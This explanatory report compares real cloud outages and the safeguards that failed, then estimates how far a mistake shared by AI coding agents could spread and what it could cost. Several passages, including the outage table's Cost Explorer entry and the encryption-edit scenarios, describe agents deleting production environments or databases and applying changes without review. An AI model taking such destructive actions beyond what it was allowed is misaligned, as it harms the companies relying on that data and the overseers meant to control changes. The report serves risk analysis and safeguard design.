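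After about 30 minutes of failed requests, the gateways loaded their stored last known good configurations, without needing the control plane or an engineer. They recovered at 22:36, according to Microsoft's timeline. A shorter wait would have restored connections sooner, but gateways could then have loaded outdated settings during a brief delay.

The control plane took longer to recover. Engineers paused the updates at 21:45, but the failures continued. Moving traffic elsewhere helped only temporarily, and attempts to add capacity ran into limits in other Azure services. At 23:55 the engineers linked the problem to the release that had slowed processing. They began reversing it in one region at 01:15. The disruption ended everywhere an hour later, after 5 hours and 45 minutes.

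Microsoft doesn't explain why pausing the updates was not enough. Retries may have sustained the load. Alvaro and colleagues point out that configuration updates often use the request-and-reply pattern, in which retries can keep a system overloaded. It's also possible that the slower control plane couldn't clear the work already waiting.

The number of affected regions is also uncertain. Microsoft names 33, but introduces them with "including", so the list may be incomplete. CNews' *Microsoft взломала собственные облака, обрушив VPN, VMware и другие сервисы* (2026) reports that Microsoft's first notices named 18. Two of those, UK West and Mexico Central, are missing from the later list, so the total may be 35 or more, unless the early notices were wrong. The regions didn't all fail at once, because the updates moved through them in sequence.

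### Other harm from valid operations that coincide

A day earlier, a planned deployment in Azure's Sweden Central region had cleared an internal service's caches during the busiest hours. Caches hold copies of recently used data, so the service had to fetch that data again from another system. Two defects made it skip the cache even more often, and traffic to the other system rose to about 20 times its normal level.

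The machines there ran out of network connections and couldn't reach their database. The database was healthy, but the health check required a connection to it, so automation kept restarting the machines. Each restart left fewer machines to handle the same traffic. Customers of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service had errors and delays for almost six hours.

Engineers added machines, processing power and memory, with little effect. At 15:40 they changed the health check so that it no longer depended on the database connection, and the service recovered within 18 minutes. They traced the extra traffic to the deployment only after the recovery. The health check had marked machines as broken when a restart could not help them, unlike the gateway check, which had marked machines as ready too early.

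Restoring service can also cause a surge of requests. The Tribune's *'Deeply sorry': Microsoft says network upgrade error triggered global outage* quotes Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna as blaming "thundering herds", or surges of simultaneous requests, for slowing recovery from the November 2026 email outage. A similar surge slowed Google's recovery in June 2025. Because of these surges, Microsoft restored its services gradually, which took longer but kept them stable.

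### How the three outages compare

| | Datadog | OpenAI | Azure gateways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the change on one machine alone | The machine loses its network | The machine sends costly requests | The gateway restarts normally |
| What turned it into a large outage | The same fault and schedule in every region | Clusters with thousands of machines | Many restarts while the control plane was slow |
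| From first impact to identifying the cause | About 5½ hours | Less than a minute | 3 hours 25 minutes |
| From first impact to full service | About 27 hours | 4 hours 22 minutes | 5 hours 45 minutes |

Datadog could in principle have found its fault on a single machine, by installing a systemd patch while Cilium was running. OpenAI would have learned very little from a test on one machine, because the harm came from the size of the cluster. In the Azure case, even a full-sized test of each change might have passed. To catch the problem, someone would have had to add up all the work about to reach the control plane and compare the total with its capacity that day.

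Making fewer changes at once would also have limited the damage at Datadog to the machines already patched. It might have prevented the overload at Azure entirely, because a gateway update does no harm if the control plane has time to respond.

### Which pattern agents would follow

Any comparison between these outages and mistakes by agents is an inference. If agents at five hundred companies followed the same instruction and made the same wrong edit, the result would most resemble the Datadog outage. As in the encryption example, the mistake could affect companies that have no connection to one another, and using a different cloud would protect a company only if the same edit were safe there.

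That can happen only if the same edit is dangerous in many places. Ubuntu's patch went to machines around the world, but it disconnected only those that had routing rules like Cilium's. The encryption edit would likewise cause lasting harm only where the database was unencrypted, Terraform was allowed to delete it and the company had no usable backup.

The agents would also need a way to apply the edit without effective review. Datadog had a careful release process, but the automatic updates didn't go through it. A company could be in the same position if people review its engineers' changes but an agent that fixes security findings applies its own without review.

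The edit could cause one large event or many small ones, depending on when the companies make it. If they made it over several months, the first to lose a database could warn the others. Their agents could make it at about the same time if a security notice reached them all at once, or if the companies had left a nightly job at its default hour, as Datadog had. Most of Datadog's machines disconnected within an hour, and companies that don't know one another would probably take longer than Datadog did to find a common cause.

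Agents that make no mistake could still cause an outage like the one at Azure. Suppose agents at five hundred companies respond to a security notice by starting to replace their servers in the same region within minutes. Every request is valid, but the provider has to launch all the replacements at once. This would cause an outage only if the companies shared a control plane and their combined requests exceeded its capacity. Providers limit how many requests each customer can make, as Datadog discovered, but a limit on each customer doesn't by itself cap the total.

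A single agent with permission to install a monitoring tool on every cluster could cause an outage like OpenAI's, even after the tool passed a test on a small cluster.

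## Which safeguards held or failed across the outages

In nearly every outage, the company already had a safeguard against the kind of mistake that caused it. The recovery times in the table are only roughly comparable because companies define the end of an outage differently.

| Outage | Trigger | Safeguard that should have caught it | Why it didn't | How the fault spread | Time to recovery | What limited the damage |
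|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datadog, March 2023 | Automatic security patch | Staged release | The patch bypassed it | Same software and update hour in every region | About 27 h | Some machines had older software or no patch yet |
| OpenAI, December 2024 | New monitoring service | Test in a staging cluster | The cluster was too small | Rollout to every cluster | 4 h 22 min | Stored DNS records, for about 20 minutes |
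| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Policy with blank fields | Staged release | Only the code went through stages | Automatic copying to every region | Up to 2 h 40 min, longer for some products | A switch that turned off the faulty check |
| Front Door, 9 October 2025 | Manual clean-up | ConfigShield | The clean-up bypassed it | Bad metadata sent to edge sites | About 8 h | Healthy sites took over traffic |
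| AWS, October 2025 | Two Enactors acting in an unlucky order | Check that a plan is new | It ran too early | Services that relied on DynamoDB | About 14½ h | Separate regions |
| Front Door, 29 October 2025 | Incompatible metadata | Health checks at each stage | The crash came later | Normal worldwide rollout | 8 h 24 min | A repaired stored configuration |
| Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Agent reportedly deleted an environment (Amazon blames a misconfigured role) | A second person's approval | The engineer didn't need it | It didn't spread | 13 h | Only one service in one region depended on it |
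| Cloudflare, February 2026 | Query with a missing value | Review and tests | They didn't cover the job running by itself | Deletions that took effect across the network | About 5 h | An engineer stopped the job |
| Azure West US, July 2026 | Repair expanded to too many devices | Check that one path stays open | It tested devices separately | Loss of a data centre's outside links | 4 h 57 min | Separate regions |
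| Azure gateways, September 2026 | Backlog of updates | Updating a few gateways at a time | An expired block released many together | Overloaded regional control planes | 5 h 45 min | Stored configurations |

In four cases (Datadog, Google Cloud, Front Door on 9 October and Cost Explorer), the harmful change never went through the safeguard. In five others, the safeguard ran but did not detect the danger. Something simpler, such as a regional boundary, a stored copy or an engineer who stopped the process, usually limited the damage.

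### Google's studies of its network failures

*Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016) analysed 103 reports that Google engineers wrote after large network failures over two years. Nearly 70 of the failures, or about two-thirds, happened while the equipment that failed was undergoing planned work, such as a router upgrade or a release of new control software.

The operation was not always the cause, and Google writes reports only for new kinds of failure. We therefore can't use the figure to estimate what share of operations lead to failures.

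Liu, Scott and colleagues (2024) report in *CAPA* that at least 58% of outages in Google's data-centre networks since 2018 resulted from management operations. Google built the CAPA system in response; it is unrelated to the similarity score of the same name. Planning software can request a change to the network, but only CAPA's middle layer can carry it out, after checking permissions, limits and the network's health.

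Liu and colleagues then reviewed the outages that operations triggered between 2018 and 2022 and judged which of CAPA's safeguards had helped or would have helped.

| Safeguard | Share of outages it could have prevented or reduced |
|---|---|
| Rate limits, monitoring and automatic stops | 74% |
| Protected network capacity | 47% |
| Backup routes that work without the routing software | 21% |
| Isolation between parts of the network | 11% |
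| At least one of these | 84% |

Engineers made these judgements about their own system with hindsight, and some of the outages had shaped its design. Google does require engineers to reproduce an outage in an automated test to confirm that a new safeguard works. Incidents caused by operations also fell by 73% between 2018 and 2022, relative to the size of the network. There was no comparison group, but CAPA was Google's main investment in reliability during that time.

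### Staged rollout with waiting time

AWS (2021) describes a typical schedule for releasing its own changes, including configuration changes. A change first runs on one machine, or on at most about 10% of requests, for at least an hour. It then goes to a region with little traffic, one availability zone at a time, and stays there for at least 12 hours before going to a busy region, where customers are likely to use every part of the new code. Later waves cover several regions at once, with shorter waits, and the whole process takes four or five working days. If an alarm goes off, the system reverses the change automatically.

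AWS can also require a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests to a particular function, before a change moves to the next stage of deployment. A rule like this could have kept Google's new quota check in its first region, because nobody had yet created a policy that used it. Salesforce releases some critical changes during a region's quiet hours and monitors them through the daily peak before releasing them more widely, so that faults that depend on load can appear first.

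A staged rollout would limit the spread of many mistakes made by a provider's own agents. It does less for a customer with only one orders database, because there is no smaller group of databases to change first. That customer would have to try the change on a copy. If agents make the same edit at five hundred companies, nobody controls the order in which it takes effect. The agent's vendor could release a new model to a few customers first, but this would help only if the vendor learned that those customers had lost their databases before it released the model to the rest.

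### Isolated cells

A cell is a separate copy of a service that serves some of the customers. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares cells to the watertight compartments of a ship. If ten cells handle equal shares of the requests and one fails, the other 90% of requests are unaffected.

Operators can divide configuration in the same way. Slack's production machines all used to take their settings from a single environment, so a bad version could reach hundreds of new machines as they started. Slack split that environment into six and assigned machines to them by availability zone.

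Cells can still fail together if one system manages them all. In 2019, Google's network controllers, their machines and the switches were in separate groups, but one job controller managed several groups. A reconfiguration meant for a single job scheduler shut down the network controllers in many zones. Liu and colleagues say proper isolation could have limited the outage to one cluster.

An agent that sends the same edit to every cell would also defeat the purpose of separating them. AWS therefore tells its teams to avoid changing several availability zones in a region at once. No such rule covers the five hundred separate companies in the encryption example.

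### Systems that keep working without their control plane

Google's networks use a form of static stability. Govindan and colleagues describe switches that keep forwarding traffic using their last known rules when the control software fails. CAPA adds backup routes between data centres. In one incident, a bug in a load balancer's traffic reports led the routing software to withdraw a route, and the backup kept traffic flowing.

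AWS also recommends that recovery require as few changes as possible, since each change may need a control plane that has failed. AWS's *Appendix A* lists creating a role as a control plane action in its identity service, so a recovery plan that starts by creating a role would fail when that control plane is down.

This safeguard would help if agents overloaded a control plane, but not if they used a working one to delete databases.

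In one failure, a small inconsistency in a map of the network led control software to reject the whole map. Govindan and colleagues at Google also recommend checking a large update against other evidence before taking much of the network offline. A controller that receives a declaration of zero web servers could likewise check whether the existing ones are still serving customers.

### Limits on how much can change per hour

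The closest test of a shared mistake in Google's studies is a bug that put the wrong intended configuration into the records for every data-centre network. Automation compared the records with the real networks, found differences everywhere and tried to reconfigure all the switches. CAPA let only a few operations through at a time and raised an alert about the unusual backlog. The operations that went through caused no congestion, because CAPA also required traffic to be moved off a switch before reconfiguring it.

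In the Cloudflare outage, the job withdrew about 1,100 prefixes in the 50 minutes before the engineer stopped it. A limit of 50 an hour would have reduced that to about 42, assuming someone noticed the smaller loss as quickly.

A rate limit can't prevent an outage caused by a single change, as with DynamoDB's endpoint. It also delays urgent repairs and can create a backlog. AWS warns that if a team allows releases only in very short time windows, changes pile up and the next release becomes riskier. The Azure gateway outage began with such a backlog.

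A limit inside each company wouldn't stop five hundred separate deletions. A cloud provider could accept all deletion requests, without trying to tell mistaken ones from legitimate ones, and keep the deleted databases for a few days so that customers had time to notice mistakes.

### Checks on the combined effect of changes

CAPA checks every request to move traffic against the network's shared spare capacity. Most parts of Google's data-centre networks have four independent groups of equipment, three of which are enough to carry the traffic. Suppose each group can carry 100 units and the network needs 300. Taking one group out of service leaves 300, so CAPA allows the first request. Taking out a second would leave 200, so that request has to wait until the first group returns. CAPA also counts a broken group as out of service, whether or not anyone planned the repair.

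Parts of the network that carries control messages have only two paths, and CAPA takes one out of service only if both are healthy. Azure's West US region needed this kind of check. It would also stop two agents from repairing both paths at once, even if neither agent had information about the other.

The check works only if it measures capacity correctly. In one Google outage, it didn't account for traffic spreading evenly over links of different speeds, so slower links filled up while the total capacity looked sufficient. Protecting capacity is the only such rule that Liu and colleagues have found to work for every kind of network operation. Databases have no equally simple measure, since one database may hold test data and another of the same size a shop's orders.

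Govindan and colleagues describe a case at Google in which an engineer meant to take two devices out of service, but a badly written pattern took out hundreds. To catch such errors of scope in large changes, Google now requires a list of devices to remove and another of devices to keep, drawn from separate data sources, and its software rejects the change if the lists conflict. If an agent removing databases built both lists from the same mistaken label, the lists could agree and still be wrong. The list of databases to keep would have to come from another source, such as the records of the teams that use them.

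### Policy checks on Terraform plans

A policy check is a program that reads a Terraform plan and rejects it if it breaks a written rule. A rule for the orders example could look like this, in simplified form:

```
reject the plan if
    it deletes a database
    and no approval names that database
```

The encryption edit would fail this check because the plan lists the deletion. The rule also gives the same result every time, however convincing the agent's explanation is. If all five hundred companies used the rule, it would stop the same mistake at each of them, provided no agent could change the rule or write its own approval.

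The check blocks only changes that someone has written a rule against. An edit that sets Terraform to skip the final snapshot deletes nothing, so the company would need a second rule for that setting.

A plan also doesn't show whether anyone is using a resource. Google once planned to remove switches from one block of a network, but a bug expanded the plan to several blocks. The mistake went through several planning systems before CAPA rejected it, because some of the switches were still carrying traffic. Similarly, a company could refuse to delete any database that had received a connection in the past day. This would protect the orders database even if the agent had labelled it unused.

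### Last known good configurations

Stored configurations reconnected Azure's gateways, but Front Door's latest copy contained the fault and DynamoDB's rollback record pointed to nothing.

Liu and colleagues point out that it can also be hard to know what to reverse when many changes are in progress. CAPA can automatically undo a partly completed request to move traffic, but it can't yet undo the operations that follow. Amazon asks reviewers to confirm before release that a change can be rolled back. Some of its teams release new code to 5% of their machines at a time but restore the old code to 33% at a time, so reversing a change is faster than making it.

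Restoring the old configuration file would not recover the data in the orders database. Turning encryption off again would also force a replacement, so Terraform would delete the empty encrypted database and create an empty unencrypted one. The company would need a backup to recover the data.

### Recovery tools that do not depend on what failed

OpenAI's engineers had to remove the faulty service through the API servers it had overloaded. Google had a similar problem when a data-centre network failure took down both sets of programs that collected its measurements. Govindan and colleagues say this is why engineers took a long time to find the cause.

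Google now keeps separate emergency tools with few dependencies. Engineers seldom use them, so a bug could stay hidden until a crisis. Google therefore tests the tools regularly at small scale and, where possible, builds them from the same code as its everyday tools. It also gives each new network feature a switch that returns the system to the older method.

A repair agent adds dependencies, such as a model service and a sign-in system. A company could use an agent for ordinary incidents and still have its engineers practise the emergency procedure without it.

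### How agents change review

At Amazon, human review is normally the last manual check before a change reaches production. AWS expects the reviewer to judge the code, the tests, the monitoring and whether the change can be reversed. Suppose a reviewer has five hours a week for 20 changes, or 15 minutes each. If agents raise the number to 80, as in the fourfold increase that Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe, each change gets less than four minutes.

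Companies can automate some of this review. Salesforce handles 250,000 code changes a week and uses automated gates instead of manual oversight for tasks such as confirming that tests cover enough of the code. That figure measures volume, not how many faults get past the gates. A second model could take over more of the review, but it may miss the same faults as the agent that wrote the code.

Agents, like people, can also write a clear and plausible justification for a dangerous change. Google engineers once planned to work on a network's power supply by turning off 30% of the switches at a time. They estimated that the network would lose about 30% of its capacity and judged the work safe, but it lost more than 50% because of how the switches shared power and connections. A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would have approved the plan. Google has since replaced such estimates with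 an automated tool.

Several programs can also produce a bad result together when each acts sensibly on the data it reads. In another Google outage, an error placed new server racks in the wrong data centre. One program treated existing switches as having moved, so it deleted their records to add them back with new locations. A second program read the records before they were added back and took many live switches out of service. The monitoring system then removed its own test programs from the affected racks, so it detected no lost traffic. Agents that coordinate through shared files could make the same mistake, and an agent relying on that monitoring system would have seen nothing wrong.

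### The case for agents

Liu and colleagues say the best practices for safe changes are well known but hard for dozens of teams and hundreds of engineers to follow every time. An agent could read the full plan, compare it with the request and run every test on every change. This would help most at small companies without a system like CAPA, which can enforce the checks whether a person or an agent makes the change.

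Govindan and colleagues argue that continuous small changes, combined with good safeguards, make a network more robust. Small changes are easier to review and reverse than a large bundle. But frequent changes can also add risk. In the DynamoDB outage, frequent plans helped to expose a timing fault. An agent could therefore reduce risk by splitting necessary work into smaller steps, or increase it by making many optional adjustments.

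Some evidence suggests that agents can find hidden faults. AWS says they found bugs in EC2, and Amazon Q helped after the DynamoDB outage. Q's task was easier than finding the fault before the outage, because the engineers already knew that something was wrong and roughly where to look.

A company could set an agent a harder test by giving it the code as it stood before each past outage, mixed with harmless changes, and counting both the faults it finds and its false alarms. If the agent flags 50 changes a week and only two are dangerous, engineers have to investigate 48 false alarms, and may start approving every flagged change without looking.

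## Estimating how far a shared agent mistake could spread

An estimate has to cover how often a harmful change gets past the checks and how much damage it does. Past outages are fairly good evidence about the damage, but there is so little evidence about the frequency that plausible guesses differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

### From a wrong change to an outage

For one kind of change at one provider, the frequency is a product of four numbers:

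harmful changes per year = changes per year × share that agents write × share of those with the mistake × share of mistakes that checks miss

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a provider makes 10,000 changes a year to its database settings and agents write 4,000 of them. If one in 1,000 of the agents' changes contains a certain mistake, agents make it four times a year. If checks miss 5% of these mistakes, one gets through every five years on average.

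The size of the outage then depends on how many regions or providers receive the change before anyone notices, and on how many other services fail as a result.

| Step | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| How often agents write this kind of change | Companies describe agents at work, but no provider seems to publish their share of production changes | Missing |
| How often the change contains the mistake | Benchmarks, in which about one submission in seven passed early checks but was wrong | Measured on test tasks, inferred for live platforms |
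| How often checks miss it | Outage reports, which leave out the mistakes that checks stopped | Inferred from single cases, with no rate |
| How many regions or providers receive it before anyone notices | Timelines of past outages | Measured for those outages, inferred for agents |
| How far dependants fail | Outside monitoring of thousands of services | Partly measured, with financial losses modelled |

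The benchmark figure is too high to use directly in the formula, because few of those wrong submissions would have caused an outage. The share with a dangerous mistake is presumably far below one in seven, but any specific number would be a guess.

The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their values in the example, which gave 0.2 harmful changes a year.

| Input | Low guess | Result per year | High guess | Result per year |
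|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share that agents write | 10% | 0.05 | 80% | 0.4 |
| Share with the mistake | 1 in 10,000 | 0.02 | 1 in 100 | 2 |
| Share that checks miss | 1% | 0.04 | 20% | 0.8 |

The share with the mistake has the largest effect on the estimate, mainly because it is the hardest input to guess. The estimate ranges from one harmful change getting through every 1,000 years, when all three inputs are low, to 16 every year, when all three are high.

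The formula gives only an average. If the four wrong changes are copies of one mistake and the same check examines each, the check will probably catch all four or miss all four. The average would still be 0.2 harmful changes a year, but they would come four at a time, once every 20 years on average.

### An illustration with 33 regions

Suppose a provider releases a faulty change to 33 regions, the number Microsoft gave for the gateway outage of September 2026. It starts with one region and adds 3, 9 and 20 more in daily waves. The release stops as soon as the fault becomes visible. This schedule is hypothetical.

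| Time until the fault becomes visible | Waves released | Regions reached |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1 | 1 |
| 30 hours | 2 | 4 |
| 60 hours | 3 | 13 |
| 80 hours | 4 | 33 |

The estimated spread depends most on how long the fault takes to become visible, ranging from one region to all 33 as that time varies. The agent's error rate affects how often mistakes happen but not how far each one spreads.

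How far a fault spreads depends on how this delay compares with the wait between waves. If the provider waited two days between waves, the fault that took 80 hours to appear would reach four regions instead of 33, but the last wave would start on the seventh day instead of the fourth. If the whole release took ten minutes, as it did for Front Door's customer settings, even a fault visible within six hours would reach every region.

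People also need time to connect a fault with a change. If the fault appears after 22 hours and engineers take three hours to find the cause, as they did in the West US outage, the second wave will have gone out. An automatic stop would keep the fault in one region.

Most faults probably appear early, but the few that don't can account for much of the damage. Suppose 90% of harmful changes stop at one region, 5% at four and 3% at 13, while 2% stay hidden and reach all 33. The average is then about 2.2 regions, and the hidden 2% account for almost a third of the affected regions. If the hidden share rises to 10% and the share that stops at one region falls to 82%, the average more than doubles, to 4.7, which does about as much harm as doubling the number of mistakes.

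At 0.2 harmful changes a year, a hidden share of 2% would mean one worldwide outage every 250 years, and a share of 10% would mean one every 50 years. Neither figure is a forecast for a whole platform, because a provider could have thousands of kinds of change, each with its own rate.

### How far the dependants fail

The number of regions affected is a poor measure of harm, because far more services rely on some regions than on others. Parametrix, which sells outage insurance, monitors more than 7,000 online service providers. Its *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) reports that about 30% of them had some disruption during the October 2025 AWS outage, which began in one region. That was almost double the share Parametrix recorded in the Google Cloud outage that June. Its *Azure AFD Outage* (2025) puts the share at about 12% for the worldwide Azure Front Door failure nine days after the AWS outage.

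A mistake that stops at one region could therefore do more harm than one that reaches all 33. These percentages are also limited because they count any disruption, from slow pages to complete failure, and weight small and large providers equally.

The outage affected customers in the same region very differently. Zywave (2025) reports that in a Moody's analysis of more than 570 service providers, 38% of AWS's clients were running again within five hours, 59% within eight and 79% within twelve. A few took more than a day. Parametrix found that for over three hours, customers had trouble launching servers in three of the region's six availability zones but only minor problems in the other three. Companies with enough servers already running had less trouble once DynamoDB was back.

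The harm a mistake does also depends on the time of day. DynamoDB was unreachable at night in the United States, which reduced the damage to American businesses. The shortage of new servers lasted into the morning, when transport and trading companies needed more of them. The same mistake at noon would probably have done more harm.

Companies often don't know what they rely on until it fails. John Snyder, who runs the IT company Net Friends, told CRN that the Front Door outage kept his sales and marketing teams out of HubSpot, a marketing tool, because they signed in through Microsoft. The same outage led the Scottish Parliament to suspend voting. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes longer chains, in which a flaw in React, a widely used library for building web pages, can destabilise Cloudflare, which can in turn take much of the internet offline. An engineer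 who approves an agent's change can't list everyone it could affect through such a chain.

### Three scenarios

| Scenario | Closest past outage | Reach | What the estimate has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mistake in a widely used service | AWS, October 2025 | One region and whatever relies on it | An agent can change the service, and checks miss the mistake |
| One configuration copied everywhere | Google Cloud, June 2025, and Front Door, 29 October 2025 | Every region of one provider | An agent can change data that the provider copies worldwide, and the copying is faster than detection |
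| The same mistake written separately at several providers | Datadog, March 2023, but only in part | Several providers | Agents at each provider share a blind spot, do similar work, cause harm in different systems and get past different checks at about the same time |

**One mistake in a widely used service** requires only one agent and one bad change. The AWS outage suggests that such a mistake could affect one region, a few global functions and perhaps a third of the online services that Parametrix monitors, and that the disruption could last about five times as long as the original fault.

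A mistake that deletes data could be worse than the outage. AWS's engineers had to restore only addresses, because the databases behind them were intact. If an agent had deleted the databases, recovery would have depended on backups.

**One configuration copied everywhere.** One agent is again enough to cause a widespread outage, because the provider's own software copies the configuration everywhere. The Google Cloud and Front Door outages both spread worldwide, but most of Google's regions recovered within about two hours, while Front Door took more than eight. The number of regions affected is therefore fairly predictable in this scenario, but the length of the outage depends on how quickly the system can restart.

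**The same mistake written separately at several providers.** None of the outages described so far took down several providers' control planes through the same fault. Datadog's outage came closest. It hit the company's machines on three clouds, but the clouds themselves kept working.

The providers' internal systems differ from one another much more than Datadog's machines, which all ran the same software. A wrong line in Google's Borg language has no exact equivalent in DynamoDB's plans or Front Door's metadata.

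Agents could still share a habit, such as leaving out error handling. But that habit would produce different faults, and different events would trigger them on different days. Google's faulty quota check did no harm for two weeks, so two providers with the same kind of gap might fail months apart, giving the second a chance to learn from the first.

Suppose a mistake by an agent has just taken down one provider. For a second provider to fail in the same way, its agents must:

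- have the same blind spot (say, a 50% chance)
- have recently done similar work (20%)
- have made an error that also does harm in the second provider's system (10%)
- have got it past that provider's checks (30%)

If each figure is the chance of one condition given the earlier ones, the chance of all four is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003, or about one in 330. These inputs are guesses, and changing two of them tenfold in the same direction would change the answer a hundredfold. The calculation leaves out timing, so it includes failures that happen weeks apart.

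Most of these assumptions would be unnecessary if the fault were in software that several providers run, such as a component of Linux. An agent that contributed a bad change to such a component could affect all of those providers without any other agent repeating the mistake.

Separate customers are also more likely than separate providers to make the same mistake, because they use the same public tools. Suppose 500 companies receive the encryption edit. If 300 have deletion protection on, 200 are at risk. If a quarter of those apply the edit without reading the plan, 50 lose their database for a while. If one in ten of those has no usable backup, 5 lose their orders permanently. These shares are made up too, but a survey could measure each one.

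### What the 2025 outages cost

Estimates of the cost of the AWS outage range from $38 million to hundreds of billions of dollars. They come from Parametrix, from CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, and from two companies quoted in the press. The Express Tribune's *AWS outage leads to estimated losses of $75 million per hour* gives a figure from Tenscope, a design agency. *Amazon’s DNS problem knocked out half the web, likely costing billions* quotes Mehdi Daoudi, chief executive of Catchpoint, which monitors internet performance.

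| Who | Estimate | What it covers | How they made it | Interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametrix | $500–650 million | Losses to US companies | Its own monitoring and financial modelling | Sells insurance that pays out after short outages |
| CyberCube | $38–581 million | Insured losses | Its own model, within three days of the outage | Sells the model to insurers |
| Tenscope | About $75 million an hour | Large online companies, mostly Amazon | Apparently from hourly revenue | None obvious beyond publicity |
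| Catchpoint's chief executive | "Hundreds of billions" | Lost productivity and delayed business | A remark to CNN, with no calculation | Sells monitoring |

The Parametrix and CyberCube estimates overlap but measure different things. Parametrix estimates what US companies lost, whether or not they had insurance. CyberCube estimates what insurers would pay. It expected a figure near the low end of its range because the outage was short, AWS might compensate customers, and many companies wouldn't bother to claim.

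Insurance policies also have waiting periods, usually 8 to 12 hours, before they cover an interruption. CyberCube's *Stress Testing the Cloud* reports that the outage lasted 15 to 16 hours, long enough to trigger some policies. But in the Moody's data, 79% of the clients were running again within 12 hours, so most of them probably couldn't have claimed under a policy with a 12-hour wait.

Both companies' conclusions could help sell their products. Parametrix says most affected companies will get nothing from ordinary insurance, and it sells an alternative. CyberCube, which sells models to insurers, says they had already modelled and priced this type of event. The figures may still be about right, but outsiders can't check either company's figures without the underlying data.

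Tenscope estimates that Amazon lost $72.8 million an hour during the outage. That equals Amazon's average hourly revenue in 2024, based on revenue of about $638 billion for the year. Tenscope therefore seems to have assumed that Amazon sold nothing during the outage and that customers didn't buy later instead.

Daoudi's figure is hard to believe. CyberCube estimated that the outage affected nearly 70,000 organisations, of which just over 2,000 were large. Even $100 billion would average about $1.4 million per affected organisation in less than a day.

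Parametrix gave no dollar figure for the Front Door outage, but judged that it affected fewer companies than the AWS outage. The Express Tribune cites a loss of $5.4 billion to Fortune 500 companies from the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a security company's faulty update crashed Windows computers around the world. That is at least eight times Parametrix's estimate for the AWS outage. Staff had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand, so a mistake copied to many machines can be very expensive if nobody can reverse it remotely.

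### Models of longer and wider failures

Insurers have modelled outages that last for days, though most of the models cover one provider at a time. *Failure of a top cloud service provider could cost US economy*, from Lloyd's, describes a 2018 scenario in which a top provider goes offline in the United States for three to six days. The modelling company AIR put the economic loss at $15 billion (range $11–19 billion) and the insured loss at up to $3 billion. The $15 billion estimate is at least 23 times Parametrix's estimate for the AWS outage, although the interruption is only five to ten times as long. Much of the gap may come from the difference in scope, because the AWS fault was in one region and many services there recovered early.

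An earlier Lloyd's report modelled a scenario closer to a failure across providers. According to eWeek's *Cloud Outage Could Cause $19 Billion in Losses, Lloyd's Estimates*, the scenario was a fault in one hypervisor, the software that divides a physical computer into virtual servers, used by many cloud providers. A fault in a shared component like this can cause failures at several providers without anyone writing the same mistake twice. A Lloyd's representative said the two reports' loss estimates weren't directly comparable because the reports covered different areas and used different methods.

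Guy Carpenter and CyberCube's *Looking Beyond the Clouds* (2019) estimates the cost of a long outage at a leading cloud provider at $14.3 billion and of a large data loss at a cloud provider at $22.2 billion. The scenarios involve attacks, not mistakes, but they suggest that destroying data could cost about 55% more than interrupting a service. An agent that deletes databases might therefore do more damage than the AWS outage suggests.

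Parametrix (2026) and the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit organisation, estimate that a 24-hour failure of AWS's Dublin region would cost UK companies £1 billion in revenue, and that the same failure in Northern Virginia would cost them £650 million. Neither estimate includes losses to the customers and suppliers of the companies that use those regions.

Parametrix announced that more than 60% of UK companies depend on the cloud for critical functions. Computer Weekly's *UK’s largest businesses dangerously exposed to cloud outages* gives the share as 11% of companies, or 64% when weighted by revenue, so the risk is concentrated in large companies.

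Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, set out how an outage turns into a loss for each customer. For a company with no backup plan, their formula comes to

loss = a × (T + V/2)

Here a is the cost of a day without the service, T is the length of the outage in days, and V is the number of days the company needs to return to normal afterward. The formula halves V because losses shrink steadily during the recovery. A company that loses €2,700 a day in a two-day outage, and takes two more days to recover, loses €8,100. If a backup plan starts after one day and cuts the remaining losses by 60%, the total falls to €4,860.

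The model is weaker on failures that involve several providers. In ordinary years, it gives one provider a 36% chance of interrupting a customer and another a 22% chance. If the two were unrelated, both interruptions would happen in about 8% of those years, but the model uses 16%. Lopez and Nkameni say they chose plausible values for these joint probabilities rather than estimating them from data. For catastrophes, they consider each provider's failure separately and say the probability is impossible to evaluate accurately.

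Regulators have used similar scenarios without establishing how likely they are. *Methodological Principles of Insurance Stress Testing* (2023), from the European Union's insurance regulator, EIOPA, includes cloud outage among five cyber scenarios. The National Bank of Belgium's *Insurance Stress Test 2022* (2022) combines a cloud outage with a bursting technology bubble, so that insurers would face claims and investment losses together. Actuarial Post's *Bank of England warns Insurers of gaps in cyber response* reports that the British regulator found insurers unsure how likely cloud outages are.

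The regulatory scenario most like a shared agent mistake is in the Bank of England's *General Insurance Stress Test 2022 instructions* (2022). In it, many firms make the same easy mistake when configuring a major cloud service, because the provider's guidelines are unclear, and attackers use the mistake to steal customer data. Insurers had to assume that this affected their largest 5% of policyholders, by exposure, in each of the healthcare, retail and professional services sectors.

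Agents that read the same unclear guidelines could easily make such a mistake. But the 5% is an instruction to insurers, not a measurement, and the harm comes from theft while every cloud service keeps running. The regulator's next exercise, in May 2026, used ransomware spread through a compromised software update, according to CyberCube's *PRA DyGIST 2026 Response Center* (2026). The regulator planned to publish the results that December.

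### The limits of reasoning from past outages

Published outages overrepresent faults that spread widely, because companies write detailed reports when a fault has reached many customers and rarely when a check stopped it in the first region. Most of the ten outages compared earlier affected more than one region, but that doesn't show that most faults do. Suppose 1,000 faulty changes enter a provider's release process. Checks stop 990 of them, nine stay in one region, and one spreads worldwide. The public might hear about only the one that spread worldwide.

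The outages are therefore better evidence of severity than of frequency. They prove that a single bad change can reach every region, and they show how long recovery can take. Calculating a rate would also require the number of changes that did no harm.

The most reassuring fact available is that no company has publicly attributed a region-wide cloud outage to a change an agent wrote. Under the statistical rule of three, if an event hasn't happened in n independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/n, with 95% confidence. For a million agent-written changes without such an outage, the limit would be three per million. But providers don't publish how many changes agents have written, and copies of one model aren't independent trials, so we would learn much less from a million nearly identical edits than from a million varied ones.

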